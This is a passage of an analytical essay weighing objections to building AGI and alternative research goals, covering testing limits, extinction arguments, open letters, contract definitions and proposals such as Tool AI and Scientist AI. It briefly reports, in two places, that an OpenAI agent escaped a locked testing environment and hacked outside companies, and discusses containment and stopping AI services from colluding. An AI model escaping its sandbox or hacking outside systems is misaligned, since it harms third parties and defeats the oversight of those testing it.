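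Testing can also miss failures that are rare per use but frequent once many people use a model. If a model passes 10,000 tests without a serious failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000, at the usual 95% level of confidence. At 100 million uses a day, that would allow up to about 30,000 serious failures daily. Even this estimate assumes that the tests resemble the way people will use the model, and nobody can guarantee that for a machine with no defined use. Testers also cannot count on containing the system they are testing. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped a locked testing environment and hacked into at least two outside companies, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

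Defenders of AGI can reply that people are general too. Nobody tests a new doctor in every situation she might meet, so hospitals rely on exams, supervision and the threat of losing her licence. But a bad doctor harms only her own patients, whereas a fault in a model is present in every copy. The reply is stronger if people introduce the machine slowly, in limited roles, with somebody responsible for each role.

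The objection applies to the goal of building a machine for every environment, because changing the method wouldn't give such a machine a list of operating conditions. It applies much less to a machine with the abilities of a well-educated adult, which a company could test and license for one job at a time. The objection would also be weaker if engineers could prove that a machine would stay within certain limits, because they would no longer have to rely on tests alone.

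### The short record of intelligent species

David Klotz argues in *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* that general intelligence itself may be dangerous to whoever has it. *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 300,000 years. Horseshoe crabs, which have nothing like general intelligence, have lasted about 1,500 times as long. Intelligence doesn't seem to have helped animals survive mass extinctions either. Those that survived the asteroid 66 million years ago tended to be small, to eat many kinds of food and to live in burrows or water. Researchers have also found that living mammal species with larger brains are at greater risk of extinction, because they have longer pregnancies and smaller litters.

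Klotz adds that humans are the only species to have created threats to its own existence, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics. He thinks this follows from general intelligence, since the understanding that lets people cure a disease also lets them design one. His argument is an objection to the goal because it implies that an AGI would have the same weakness even if it shared human values perfectly.

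The comparison with horseshoe crabs is weaker than it looks because they are a family of many species, most of them extinct, while *Homo sapiens* is a single species. Klotz acknowledges a similar problem, that people notice the simple lineages that survived and forget those that died out. Humans may also not be the only organisms to endanger themselves. Cyanobacteria, another of his examples of long survival, filled the air with oxygen, which was poisonous to much of the life then on Earth and may have helped cause a severe ice age.

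Evidence about species also carries over poorly to machines, which don't bear young and can be copied by engineers. The more important question is whether humanity would last longer with AGI than without it, and comparing how long species survive doesn't answer it. Humans already have general intelligence and the weapons it produced. AGI might help them invent worse weapons, or it might help them stop a pandemic or deflect an asteroid. Klotz calls the possibility of preventing such disasters the most compelling objection to his argument. He replies that people have so far created dangers faster than they have learned to prevent them, but humanity's record is a single case over a short time.

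He therefore asks only that those who build AGI show they can manage the risks, and doesn't call for a prohibition. He also considers harm to the machines. If an AGI were conscious, its makers would have duties to it like those of parents to a child. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger has proposed a moratorium until 2050 on research that risks creating artificial consciousness. Concern for the machines would count only against conscious AGI, and none of the main definitions requires AGI to be conscious.

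### When to wait and when to give up

A simple calculation shows why it matters whether the danger depends on the method. Suppose AGI would be worth B if it went well, a catastrophe would cost 9B, and never building AGI counts as zero. All the numbers here are invented. If the risk of catastrophe is 10%, the expected value of building AGI now is

0.9 × B − 0.1 × 9B = 0

so building it is no better than giving it up. Now suppose that a delay would cost 5% of B, because people would go without the benefits for some years, but would give researchers time to find a method that cut the risk to 2%. The expected value becomes

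0.98 × 0.95B − 0.02 × 9B ≈ 0.75B

Waiting is then much better than either building AGI now or giving it up. But if the risk stayed at 10% under every method, the value after the delay would be slightly below zero, and giving up would be better.

Whether AGI is too dangerous to aim at also depends on how bad a catastrophe would be. Someone who counts the loss of all future generations might judge a catastrophe to be 99 times as bad as successful AGI would be good. Even a 2% risk would then be too high, and AGI would be worth building after the delay only if the risk fell below about 1%. Two people can therefore agree on every fact about AI and still disagree about whether to wait or give up.

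Nobody knows yet whether a safe method exists. Suppose there is an even chance that researchers will find one during the delay and cut the risk to 2%, and that otherwise everyone will give up. With the harm from a catastrophe back at 9B, waiting is worth half of 0.75B, or about 0.38B, which is still better than giving up at once. Even someone who thinks Yampolskiy is as likely to be right as wrong should then prefer to wait. The argument is weakest where it assumes that everyone would stop if researchers found no safe method. Companies that had spent years preparing to build AGI would have a strong incentive to decide that their method was safe enough.

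### What the open letters ask for

The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute released on 22 October 2025, calls for a prohibition with two conditions for lifting it. According to *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), scientists must broadly agree that developers will proceed "safely and controllably", and there must be "strong public buy-in". The first condition concerns method and timing, and the second concerns legitimacy. If Yampolskiy is right, the first condition should never be met, and the prohibition would amount to a permanent ban.

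Signatories disagree about whether the statement calls for a ban. The AI researcher Stuart Russell says it is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. Another signatory, writing in Asia Times, describes it as a call for a global ban, in contrast to the temporary pause proposed in 2023. Both descriptions are fair, since the statement sets conditions for ending the prohibition but no date.

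The statement doesn't mention AGI, and how much it covers depends on what superintelligence means. Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) describes it as AI "vastly more capable than humans". The institute's definition, AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks, is less demanding. A system that equalled a well-educated adult wouldn't meet the institute's definition, but Aguirre's full AGI comes close, and a system that met OpenAI's definition of AGI might too.

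The open letter "Pacing the Frontier", published on 28 July 2026, asks for much less. It asks Washington to back international work on the technical and political tools people would need to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (Willison, 2026). The tools are for slowing development if that ever becomes necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*), and the letter doesn't ask anyone to slow down now. Its signatories include Anthropic's Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and both companies endorsed it, according to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. People can sign such a letter while working as hard as they can to build AGI, because being able to slow down later is valuable to anyone who thinks the risk might turn out to be high.

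Amodei went further in September, in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside the laboratories, that the industry coordinate the pace of progress, and that countries cooperate. Anthropic committed to the first proposal without waiting for its competitors. All three concern how to pursue AGI rather than whether to pursue it. Sam Altman gave a similar reason for slowing down, saying, according to Axios, that society may need time to "harden around" new capabilities.

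State lawmakers set a stricter condition in a letter of 4 September, which the New York State Assembly (2026) published. They asked the laboratories to agree immediately on a framework for pacing, and to work together until progress on safety has "demonstrably surpassed" the race for capability. This too is an objection to timing. Their condition is hard to apply because safety and capability have no common scale. A limit on the risk of catastrophe would be easier to reason about, as in the calculation above, but somebody would have to estimate that risk and decide how much to accept.

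## Who set the goal and whose interests it serves

How much risk of catastrophe to accept is a political question, and some critics say that whether to pursue AGI at all is one too. They think a few companies and their backers made that choice, presented it as a technical one and left everyone else out of it.

### Values inside the definitions

*Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) starts from the idea that intelligence is a thick concept, meaning it both describes and evaluates. Suppose a student passes an exam by memorising the textbook's answers. Two teachers can agree on everything she did and still disagree about whether it showed intelligence, because one values correct answers and the other values working things out. Watching her for longer wouldn't settle their disagreement. Disability advocates similarly complain that standard intelligence tests ignore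 what people can do in their ordinary social surroundings.

If intelligence is a thick concept, anyone who defines AGI also judges what kind of machine is worth building. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues accept this, since no definition could avoid it, but they object that people often make the judgement without saying so. They identify nine choices that a definition can involve.

One question is whether to measure intelligence by economic value. OpenAI's definition of AGI counts "economically valuable work", which suggests that other work matters less. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, proposed a test in which a machine must turn $100,000 into $1 million within several months. A machine might pass by speculating in shares, which could benefit nobody but its owner. Morris and her co-authors reject purely economic definitions because people value other things too.

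Another choice is whether AGI needs a body. Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple, suggested that a machine should be able to walk into an average American home and make coffee. Morris and her co-authors leave physical tasks out of their levels without explaining why, although success at a task like making coffee is easy to check. The choice affects whether laboratories hire roboticists, and perhaps whether machines first replace cleaners or accountants.

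A definition of AGI can also count only what a machine achieves, or it can require the machine to work as a human mind does. Morris and her co-authors count only outcomes, which are easier to measure, so whether a machine is conscious doesn't affect whether they call it AGI. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues think such choices influence which research gets funded. They cite a researcher who knew of no grants available in 2023 for studying consciousness in AI.

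The other six choices are as follows.

| Choice | One answer | Another answer |
|---|---|---|
| Generality | Goertzel: a system should carry knowledge from one setting to another | Bostrom: a machine could match people without general intelligence |
| Individual or group | Chollet: test one system by itself | Bostrom: compare machines with the combined intelligence of humanity |
| Goals | Legg and Hutter: intelligence is the ability to achieve goals, whatever they are | Intelligence includes judging which goals are worth pursuing |
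| Measurement | Morris and co-authors: leave out what nobody can measure | Bostrom: include collective intelligence, even if nobody can measure it |
| Tasks | Agüera y Arcas and Norvig: language models already have the most important parts of AGI, despite weak arithmetic in 2023 | Marcus: arithmetic and logic are necessary |
| A general factor | Hernández-Orallo and co-authors: look in machines for a factor like Spearman's g | Treat a total score as a summary that may have many causes |

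The choice of whether to define intelligence as including the ability to judge goals has the clearest political consequences. On Legg and Hutter's definition, a machine could be extremely intelligent while turning everything it could reach into paperclips, to use Bostrom's example. Engineers who accept this definition may build machines that serve any goal their owners choose, while engineers who think intelligence includes judging goals might build machines that object to bad orders. A dictator would prefer an obedient machine, but so would many people who worry about losing control, because a machine that could reject bad goals could also reject good ones.

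Even a scale that looks neutral can favour one future over another. Morris's levels are modelled on those for self-driving cars, which engineers presented as an aid to clear communication. But Blili-Hamelin and colleagues cite research which found that the self-driving levels promote a single vision of transport. Those levels measure only automation, so a city that doubled its bus service would not move up the scale.

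These arguments show that definitions of AGI involve values, but so do all practical goals. A laboratory that tries to find more cancers has decided that this matters more than treating back pain. A definition also doesn't have to commit anyone to building what it describes. A toxicologist can measure how deadly a poison is without wanting anyone to make it, and Yoshua Bengio helped to define AGI while warning about the dangers of building it. People who do want to build AGI still have to give reasons beyond the definition.

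### Who gains from the promise

In *The Myth of AGI*, Hanna and Bender (2025) say they think the term's vagueness is useful to people who raise money for AGI. They call it a "vague signifier" for a technology that will somehow bring endless abundance, and say it helps executives avoid accountability for the private and public money they collect. They also object to Sam Altman's suggestion of giving everyone a share of access to AGI, or "universal basic compute", saying that a chance to direct a supercomputer wouldn't meet people's needs.

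They also say that promises of AGI helped motivate a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, which the US House passed in 2025. The Senate then removed it by 99 to 1, so those promises had limited influence on lawmakers.

The AI Now Institute, a US policy research group, calls AGI "the argument to end all other arguments". If a machine is going to solve every problem, building it seems more important than anything else, and any harm it causes along the way seems acceptable. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, has defended the emissions of data centres by arguing that AGI has the best chance of solving climate change. AI Now points out that people who promoted earlier technical fixes at least had to show how those fixes would work.

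Schmidt's argument could hold, depending on the probabilities. The world emits roughly 40 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, or about 110 million tonnes a day. Suppose a new data centre will emit 10 million tonnes over its lifetime. If it brought the end of all emissions forward by one day, it would prevent eleven times as much as it emitted, so it would need about a 9% chance of doing so to break even. But AGI would have to arrive, it would have to find a solution, governments would have to adopt the solution, and this data centre would have to make it all happen a day sooner. If each step had a 50% chance, given the ones before it, the overall chance would be about 6%, and the data centre would be expected to cause more emissions than it prevented. AI Now is especially doubtful about the third step, because much of what climate policy lacks is political will and international cooperation.

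A claim can be true even if somebody profits from it, as when a drug company correctly says that its drug works. Hanna and Bender describe chatbots as good at one thing, predicting words, and doubt that such programs could do science by themselves. This doubt was easier to defend in June 2025 than after AI systems produced hundreds of mathematical manuscripts in 2026, though many of the claims about those systems come from the companies that built them. Their scepticism is more convincing about homelessness, which California's governor, Gavin Newsom, has suggested AI could solve, because an AI that can write proofs doesn't give a city the houses it lacks.

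AI Now argues that warnings of extinction also help the industry, by making AI look all-powerful. This may be true of some warnings, but it is a poor explanation of those from Yudkowsky and Soares, whose demands would end the companies' main business. Critics who treat both promises and warnings as marketing can take almost anything an insider says about AGI as confirmation of their view. A financial interest is a good reason to ask for evidence from people who don't share it, but we can't infer from that interest what the evidence will show.

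### The $100 billion definition

OpenAI's contract with Microsoft is the clearest case of a financial interest shaping a definition of AGI. In 2019, when Microsoft first invested, OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies". Under one clause, Microsoft would lose its rights once OpenAI achieved AGI, so the clause originally limited what an investor could own.

The charter's definition was too loose for this purpose. The Daily Star's *OpenAI’s AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* compares it to a US Supreme Court justice's remark about obscenity, "I know it when I see it". Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, quotes a report by The Information about an undisclosed 2023 agreement, under which OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems could generate about $100 billion, the maximum total profits its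 earliest investors were entitled to. According to The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns*, the systems also had to outperform humans at most commercially valuable work. OpenAI was then losing money and didn't expect an annual profit until 2029.

The $100 billion figure in the contract's profit test came from what investors could claim, not from a theory of intelligence, so the test could give strange results. Suppose three companies each built a machine that could do any job as well as any person, and competition drove the price down to the cost of running it. Consumers would gain enormously, but OpenAI might never make $100 billion from its machine, which would then not be AGI under the contract.

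Each company also had an interest in when AGI was declared, since an early declaration would free OpenAI from its obligations and a late one would protect Microsoft's access. Until October 2025, OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI, according to Fortune (2025). OpenAI (2025) then announced that an independent panel would have to verify any declaration, and that it would keep sharing revenue with Microsoft until the panel did so. Microsoft's share was 20%, so on annual sales of $20 billion, OpenAI would owe Microsoft $4 billion a year until the panel verified AGI.

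OpenAI (2026) says that under the deal that replaced the clause in April 2026, its payments will continue until 2030, up to a cap and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". In The Irish Times' *OpenAI and Microsoft loosen ties in revised AI deal* (2026), a person familiar with Microsoft's position says the company gave up its exclusive rights in return for certainty and no longer has to fear that OpenAI will trigger the clause.

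The profit test is weak evidence that AGI is only about money, because contracts often define words for their own purposes. An insurer, for example, may define a flood differently from a geographer. The test is better evidence about who makes the decisions. Two companies turned a promise to keep AGI out of an investor's hands into an ordinary licence with an expiry date, and they did so without consulting the rest of humanity, which OpenAI's charter says AGI should benefit.

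### AGI as a political proposal

Eryk Salvaggio told Hendrix that AGI is currently "a political organization", meaning a way of organising society, rather than a technology. He thinks a definition of AGI usually reveals the society its author hopes for. For example, a machine passes Suleyman's test by making money. Salvaggio advises policymakers to ask whether they would accept the same proposal if it came with a different technology. If a company wants cheap public land and an exemption from state laws to build AGI, a minister could ask whether she would grant these to a company that promised better batteries.

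Salvaggio also worries that people will use AGI to replace political argument. An AGI might calculate the cheapest valley to flood for a reservoir, but it would still matter to the people living there that somebody heard their case first. He thinks the process of disagreement is part of what a democracy produces, so using a machine to "solve" democracy would end it.

Salvaggio goes too far when he says that AGI is a way of organising society. A government, a single company or every citizen in equal shares could own the same machine, with very different results. Hendrycks and colleagues' definition implies none of these arrangements. But a decision to spend public money on AGI, or to exempt its builders from a law, is political, and Salvaggio's question is a good one to ask about it.

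Milton Mueller calls the idea of AGI incoherent in *Artificial General Intelligence*, and thinks it also distracts governments from problems they could deal with now. According to Malone, Mueller would prefer separate rules for each field, with doctors regulating medical AI and lawyers handling copyright. Lindsay (2025) makes a similar complaint about national security in *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*. He compares AGI to cyber threats, where talk of catastrophic warfare drew attention away from the far more common problem of espionage. He thinks talk of AGI hides ordinary military problems, such as commanders who expect too much of automated systems and start wars that drag on. He adds that defence contractors and officials gain from fear of losing a race for superintelligence.

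Mueller's remedy works best when an AI product belongs to one field. When OpenAI's agents hacked into outside companies during tests in July 2026, medical and copyright regulators had no reason to be watching. Yet lawmakers could require laboratories to secure such tests without mentioning AGI. Researchers could test whether the idea of AGI distracts lawmakers by checking whether legislatures that spend more time debating it pass fewer rules on matters such as medical AI and fraud.

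### The TESCREAL thesis

In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), Gebru and Torres trace the goal to ideas as well as money. TESCREAL is their acronym for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Transhumanists want to enhance people with technology, for example by extending life indefinitely. Extropians, singularitarians and cosmists expect technology to transform humanity more radically, in some versions by spreading minds through space. Rationalists in this sense are the community that formed around Yudkowsky's writings on clear thinking. Effective altruists try to do as much good as they can, and longtermists give great weight to the distant future.

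Gebru and Torres argue that the values behind much of the pursuit of AGI are rooted in twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics. They say that the eugenicists' racism, sexism and ableism remain widespread in the movement to build AGI, and lead to systems that harm marginalised groups and centralise power.

Some of the historical links are easy to find. Julian Huxley, the biologist who popularised the word "transhumanism" in a 1957 essay, was a prominent eugenicist. Ben Goertzel, who helped spread the term AGI, also wrote *A Cosmist Manifesto*. Torres (2023), in *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, notes that the investor Marc Andreessen once called himself a "TESCREAList" on Twitter. But that is weak evidence, because his critics had invented the label and he may have been joking.

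In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan asks whether the label tells us anything. James Hughes, who runs the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, and Eli Sennesh, a researcher at Vanderbilt University, are harsher. In their essay *Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL* (listed by Bungacast, 2025), they accuse critics of tying different philosophies into one reactionary bundle and blaming it on a Silicon Valley elite. They would rather correct the faults of these philosophies and develop a left-wing futurism.

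Defenders of the label can reply that most of it fits Bostrom and Yudkowsky, and that people can share ideas without conspiring. Globaia notes in a summary of the paper that not everyone associated with these movements holds all the views, and that many people who work on AI don't know how close they are to the movements. But the overlap explains less than Gebru and Torres suggest. An effective altruist who buys malaria nets may have no opinion about AGI. Yudkowsky wants to stop companies from building superintelligence, so beliefs he shares with the builders can't by themselves explain why they build it. The goal is also older than the bundle. McCarthy and his colleagues proposed the Dartmouth workshop in 1955, two years before Huxley's essay and about three decades before transhumanism became a movement. The bundle therefore can't explain where the goal came from, though it might help explain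 why interest in it revived.

Even a goal with a shameful origin can be a good one. Rejecting an idea merely because of its origin is what philosophers call the genetic fallacy. The statistician Ronald Fisher was a committed eugenicist, but doctors still rightly test drugs using methods he developed.

An idea's origin can still matter to people who accepted the idea on trust. Suppose a town learns that its mayor chose the site for a bridge because his brother owned the land. The site may be the best one, but the town can no longer assume that anybody compared it with others. Similarly, if researchers adopted AGI as a goal because of a few founders' hopes for a transhuman future, its popularity doesn't show that anybody has weighed it against the alternatives.

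Gebru and Torres don't commit the genetic fallacy when they say that discriminatory attitudes still affect AI systems, because this is a claim about the present. To test it, researchers would have to check whether systems from companies that pursue AGI discriminate more than similar systems from companies that don't. The image-recognition failures at Google, Apple and Meta show that AI can treat Black people badly, but not that the pursuit of AGI caused them.

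### Whether anybody agreed to it

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues write that when large corporations are alone in promoting a vision of AGI, whose values win becomes "a question of power divorced from legitimacy". One reply is that people have rarely voted on new technologies. Nobody held a referendum on the telephone or the web. But in 1978 Austrians narrowly voted against opening a finished nuclear power station at Zwentendorf, and it never went into service. The case for a vote is stronger when people can't avoid a technology or undo its effects, and nobody could opt out of an economy run by AGI the way someone could do without a telephone.

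Another reply is that people show what they want by what they use. Hundreds of millions of people use chatbots. This is good evidence that they want general-purpose help but much weaker evidence that they want AGI, since someone who likes help with her emails hasn't asked for a machine that could do her whole job.

People may also use a technology they would vote against. Suppose each illustrator in a city can earn $20 a day more by using AI, whatever the others do, but once they all use it, prices fall and each loses $50 a day. They will all use it, and each will end up $30 a day worse off. They might all vote to ban it while paying for it every month. Their customers would gain from the lower prices, however, so neither the illustrators' use of AI nor their vote would settle what the public wants.

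Pollsters can ask people about the goal directly, but the results depend heavily on the wording. A poll of 1,000 randomly chosen adults has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points, and rewording the question can easily shift the result by more than that. The same person might welcome AI that could cure cancer and reject AI that could replace her at work, although AGI might do both. A fair question would specify the kind of AGI and let people answer "not yet". The Statement on Superintelligence calls for public support but doesn't say how to measure it.

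If a country voted for AGI after a long and fair debate, its citizens could no longer complain that nobody had asked them. The vote would not show that the goal is good, because a majority can choose something harmful. Weizenbaum's objection would therefore still apply, as would Yudkowsky and Soares's.

An American referendum on AGI would leave out nearly everyone who might have to live with the result, since the United States has about 4% of the world's people. Later generations would have no vote either. Democracies usually deal with this by letting later voters reverse earlier decisions, as when a new parliament repeals an old tax. But voters couldn't reverse a decision to build AGI if it gave its owners enough power to ignore elections, or if nobody could control it. A mandate to build AGI would therefore need to include a workable way for later voters to stop it.

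## What critics would aim at instead

A vote on AGI would be fairer if voters had an alternative. An objection to a goal is also stronger when the critic can offer a better one, because people may reasonably prefer a flawed goal to none. Critics have proposed at least six alternatives to AGI. To compare them, we need to know which objections each one avoids, how to measure progress towards it, and whether it is just AGI under another name.

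### Many goals, chosen by many people

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues want the field to pursue many specific goals. If it must have a single overall aim, they want that aim to be human benefit. They regard disagreement about goals as healthy in a society whose members hold different values. They make an exception for emergencies such as the climate crisis, when people may need to agree on one goal to act together. People would decide democratically what benefits them, and anyone could question a proposal and hold those in charge to account.

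Researchers could follow this advice without defining general intelligence, and doing so would address much of the complaint about legitimacy. They could measure progress on each goal, but they couldn't add the results together. A funder who could afford only one project would still have to choose between malaria and machine translation, and couldn't work out from "human benefit" how many translated books are worth one life. The proposal also does little to reduce danger, because a company could combine separate groups' work on planning, memory and robotics into an AGI that none of those groups had aimed to build.

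### A machine that learns quickly

Goldfeder and colleagues, who reject the usual definitions of AGI, propose Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI) instead. Such an AI could learn to outperform people at anything they can do, and could also learn useful tasks that people can't do. They would measure it by how fast it learns. They don't expect one program to do everything, and argue that a system that has to fold both proteins and laundry will probably fold proteins worse than AlphaFold unless it has a specialised part for that task.

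This answers the conceptual objection, because SAI isn't meant to be general and learning time is easy to measure. But the score still depends on the choice of tasks. Suppose system A learns a new language in 1 hour and a new kind of surgery in 100, while system B needs 20 hours for either. B is faster on average if languages and surgery count equally (20 hours against 50.5), but A is faster if nine tasks in ten are languages (about 11 hours against 20). Goldfeder and colleagues count tasks beyond human ability only if they have "utility", but they leave others to define it. Their complaint that OpenAI's list of tasks keeps growing applies to SAI too, since people keep finding new things to do.

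SAI is close to AGI under another name. Its authors say it most resembles Chollet's definition, which they decline to call general. SAI is also more ambitious than AGI as Hendrycks and colleagues define it, because it must exceed people, not just match a well-educated adult.

SAI may therefore give people more reason to worry about work. New occupations have protected workers so far, but an occupation that a person learns in two years and a machine learns in a week will offer little protection. Safety may also be harder to ensure, because a company can test the abilities a system has today but not those it will learn next month. Companies could reduce this problem by freezing each specialist system before release, but customers would then lose the adaptability that SAI aims for. Goldfeder and colleagues mention fears of mass unemployment and loss of human control in their introduction, but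 they don't argue that SAI would reduce either danger.

### Services instead of an agent

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) separates developing an AI system from using it. Under Drexler's proposal, Comprehensive AI Services, people would have a growing collection of services, each with a limited task, instead of one agent that improves itself and does everything. One of the services would develop new ones, so the collection could eventually cover almost anything people wanted.

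Drexler uses translation to argue that a system can have broad knowledge and still do a narrow job. A superb translator might need knowledge of chemistry, history and psychology, but its task ends when it has translated the text. If engineers reward it for quality and for using little computing power, they give it no incentive to use any on planning for the future. Drexler also thinks that several systems with different abilities could check one another's work, and that engineers could make it hard for them to collude.

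People could measure progress by the range and quality of the services. Whether the collection counts as AGI depends on whether a definition requires a single system. Drexler presents it as a form of general intelligence, so he objects to the agent rather than to generality. He accepts that services could automate human work thoroughly, help bad actors and make dangerous agents easier to build.

He also argued that companies would gain little from building risky, self-modifying agents, because services could do the same things. But even ordinary agents save the cost of supervision. Suppose a job has 50 steps and a person takes three minutes to approve each one. At $40 an hour, approval costs $100. If computing costs another $5, an agent that needs no approval does the job for $5 instead of $105. This gives companies a strong incentive to remove the person who keeps the services separate.

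### Tool AI and Scientist AI

Aguirre would forbid full AGI and build tools that lack at least one of its three properties, or have them only within safe limits. In "Engineering the future", a chapter of his book *Keep The Future Human*, he argues that engineers could combine such tools into a general and highly capable system, as long as people could understand how the parts worked together. People would make the important decisions. Where the system acted on its own, its makers would have to state the probability of failure and justify the figure.

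That requirement is strict. Even a system that fails only once in a million actions will fail three or four times a year if it takes 10,000 actions a day. Aguirre hopes that engineers will be able to prove some properties mathematically, for example that a person can always switch the system off. So far they can do this only for short programs and simple properties.

Tool AI would reduce the danger from autonomy, but Aguirre still expects it to displace many workers over several years, and he wants some form of basic income or shared assets. He admits that cures would take longer to arrive, which he calls "a real cost". His combined system might count as AGI under the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues, which doesn't require autonomy, but he rules out full AGI in his own sense.

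Bengio and colleagues call their non-agentic proposal Scientist AI. One part would suggest theories to explain the data, and another would use those theories to answer questions, giving a probability with each answer. If a thousand websites say that a herb cures colds, a language model may repeat the claim, while Scientist AI would try to explain why people wrote it. Perhaps the herb works, or perhaps most colds go away within a week and people credit whatever they took.

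Researchers could test whether about 80% of the answers that a Scientist AI rates as 80% likely turn out to be true. They would also have to check that the answers were informative, because a forecaster who predicts a 30% chance of rain every day will pass the first test in any town where it rains on 30% of days. Bengio founded a nonprofit, LawZero, in June 2025 to develop Scientist AI. In 2026 it is best regarded as a research programme, since the published proposal is a plan and laboratories don't yet have a finished system they could choose over an agent.

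### Humanist superintelligence

Only one of the six proposals comes from the head of a large laboratory, Mustafa Suleyman, who now runs Microsoft AI. His *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (2025) describes very advanced AI that serves people, works mostly within particular domains and has limited autonomy. He rejects the idea of a race to AGI. In January 2026 he added that containment, the ability to set and enforce limits on a system, has to come before alignment with human values, according to NDTV Profit's *You Can’t Steer Something You Can’t Control* (2026).

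Suleyman's main example is MAI-DxO, a Microsoft system that diagnosed 85% of a set of very difficult published medical cases, while doctors diagnosed about 20%. The doctors worked without colleagues, reference books or search engines, so the comparison exaggerates the gap. Still, anyone can understand the measure, and a diagnostic system doesn't need freedom to act outside the clinic. Suleyman also wants everyone to have an AI companion that helps them learn, act and get things done, which is hard to describe as domain-specific.

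The six proposals compare as follows.

| Proposal | Measure of progress | What it mainly escapes | What remains | Is it AGI? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many goals (Blili-Hamelin and colleagues) | One for each goal | Vagueness, exclusion | Dangerous combinations | No |
| SAI (Goldfeder and colleagues) | Speed of learning on chosen tasks | The claim to be general | Safety, work, ownership | Nearly, by Chollet's definition |
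| Services (Drexler) | Range and quality of services | Reliance on one powerful agent | Misuse, job losses | Yes, if a collection can count |
| Tool AI (Aguirre) | Limits on failure, results in use | Much of the danger from autonomy | Misuse, job losses | Possibly, if autonomy isn't required |
| Scientist AI (Bengio and colleagues) | Accurate, informative probabilities | Goals of its own | Misuse, conversion into an agent | Possibly, if autonomy isn't required |
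| Humanist superintelligence (Suleyman) | Results in each domain | Open-ended autonomy, if the limits hold | Work, ownership | Depends on how separate the domains stay |

### One disease, three laboratories

Suppose three laboratories want a drug for a fatal lung disease that nobody understands. They have to find a cause, choose a protein or other target in the body, design a molecule that affects it, check that the molecule isn't poisonous, and test it on patients. About nine in ten drugs that enter human trials fail.

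An AGI programme would build one system to run a whole drug discovery project. The system would read the research, choose a target, design molecules, direct laboratory robots and change its plan when an experiment failed. It would still have to wait years to learn whether patients live five years longer, and it would need other people's permission to treat them. Its makers couldn't list in advance everything it might do, and the knowledge that lets it avoid poisonous molecules would also let it design them.

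A laboratory that preferred narrow systems might build one program to predict the shapes of proteins, another to propose molecules and a third to predict side effects. Each could be better at its task than any person, and the laboratory could test each one separately. But if the researchers targeted the lungs and the disease began in the gut, none of the programs could detect the mistake, and they would keep designing molecules for the lungs until a person corrected it.

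A non-agentic scientific model would produce competing explanations for a disease, perhaps giving a 50% probability to an infection, 30% to an immune disorder and 20% to a genetic fault. If three equally expensive experiments could each confirm or rule out one explanation, it would recommend testing for the infection first, because that would remove the most uncertainty on average. People would have to run the experiment and decide what to do next, so the model couldn't continue the project overnight on its own. It also couldn't stop a user from asking how to make the disease worse.

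How much autonomy helps depends on which stages take the most time. Suppose a drug now takes four years to design and eight years to test and approve. If narrow systems halve the design time, the drug arrives after ten years. If AGI cuts design time to four months, the drug arrives after eight years and four months. The twenty-month difference would matter to patients, but better understanding might matter more. If it doubled the share of drugs that succeed in trials, a hundred trials would produce twenty drugs instead of ten. If Scientist AI works, it might provide that understanding just as well as AGI could.

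Defenders of AGI can reply that open-ended research needs general abilities. For decades most doctors blamed stomach ulcers on acid and stress. In the early 1980s Barry Marshall and Robin Warren found that bacteria caused many of them. They had to notice something that didn't fit, doubt what the textbooks said and invent ways to test their idea, which included Marshall drinking a culture of the bacteria. A set of programs designed to find better antacids would have missed the bacterial cause.

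This is a good reply to anyone who wants only narrow systems, but people can supply the generality those systems lack. Keep The Future Human argues that physics already has physicists, who need better tools rather than a replacement. Drexler's translator also shows that a machine can have knowledge of every subject and still have a limited job. The ulcer example therefore supports broad knowledge and flexible reasoning more than autonomy. The case for an autonomous machine is strongest where there are too few scientists to follow up its suggestions, as there may be for rare diseases.

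### Dropping the word and dropping the aim

A laboratory can stop talking about AGI and keep building the same general-purpose models, since they already sell and one model can serve many kinds of customer. If a general model costs $1 billion to train and has 1,000 applications, training costs $1 million per application. A company would prefer 1,000 specialised models only if each cost less than that or worked well enough to justify the extra cost.

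Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has called AGI milestones "kind of senseless". TechRadar's *Jensen Huang says AGI doesn’t really matter* reports that he would rather ask whether AI does useful work and generates "profitable tokens". TechRadar objects that scams are profitable too. Nvidia sells the chips that general models run on, so it can profit from those who pursue AGI even while Huang dismisses the goal.

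Microsoft shows how hard it is to tell whether a company has changed its aim. Axios' *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push* (2025) interpreted Suleyman's programme as an attempt to catch up in the race to AGI. In February 2026 he predicted that AI would fully automate most white-collar tasks within 12 to 18 months, according to Outlook Business' *Microsoft May Launch Its Own AI Model This Year* (2026), although his essay had promised AI that supports human roles rather than taking them away. TechRadar's *Microsoft AI CEO outlines hopes to build “humanist superintelligence”* (2026) reports that the models he announced later that year included one for reasoning and one for coding. In November he said that everyone in the industry was working towards safe and beneficial AGI, according to Sina's *微软AI负责人苏莱曼：支持OpenAI提高透明度的倡议* (2026).

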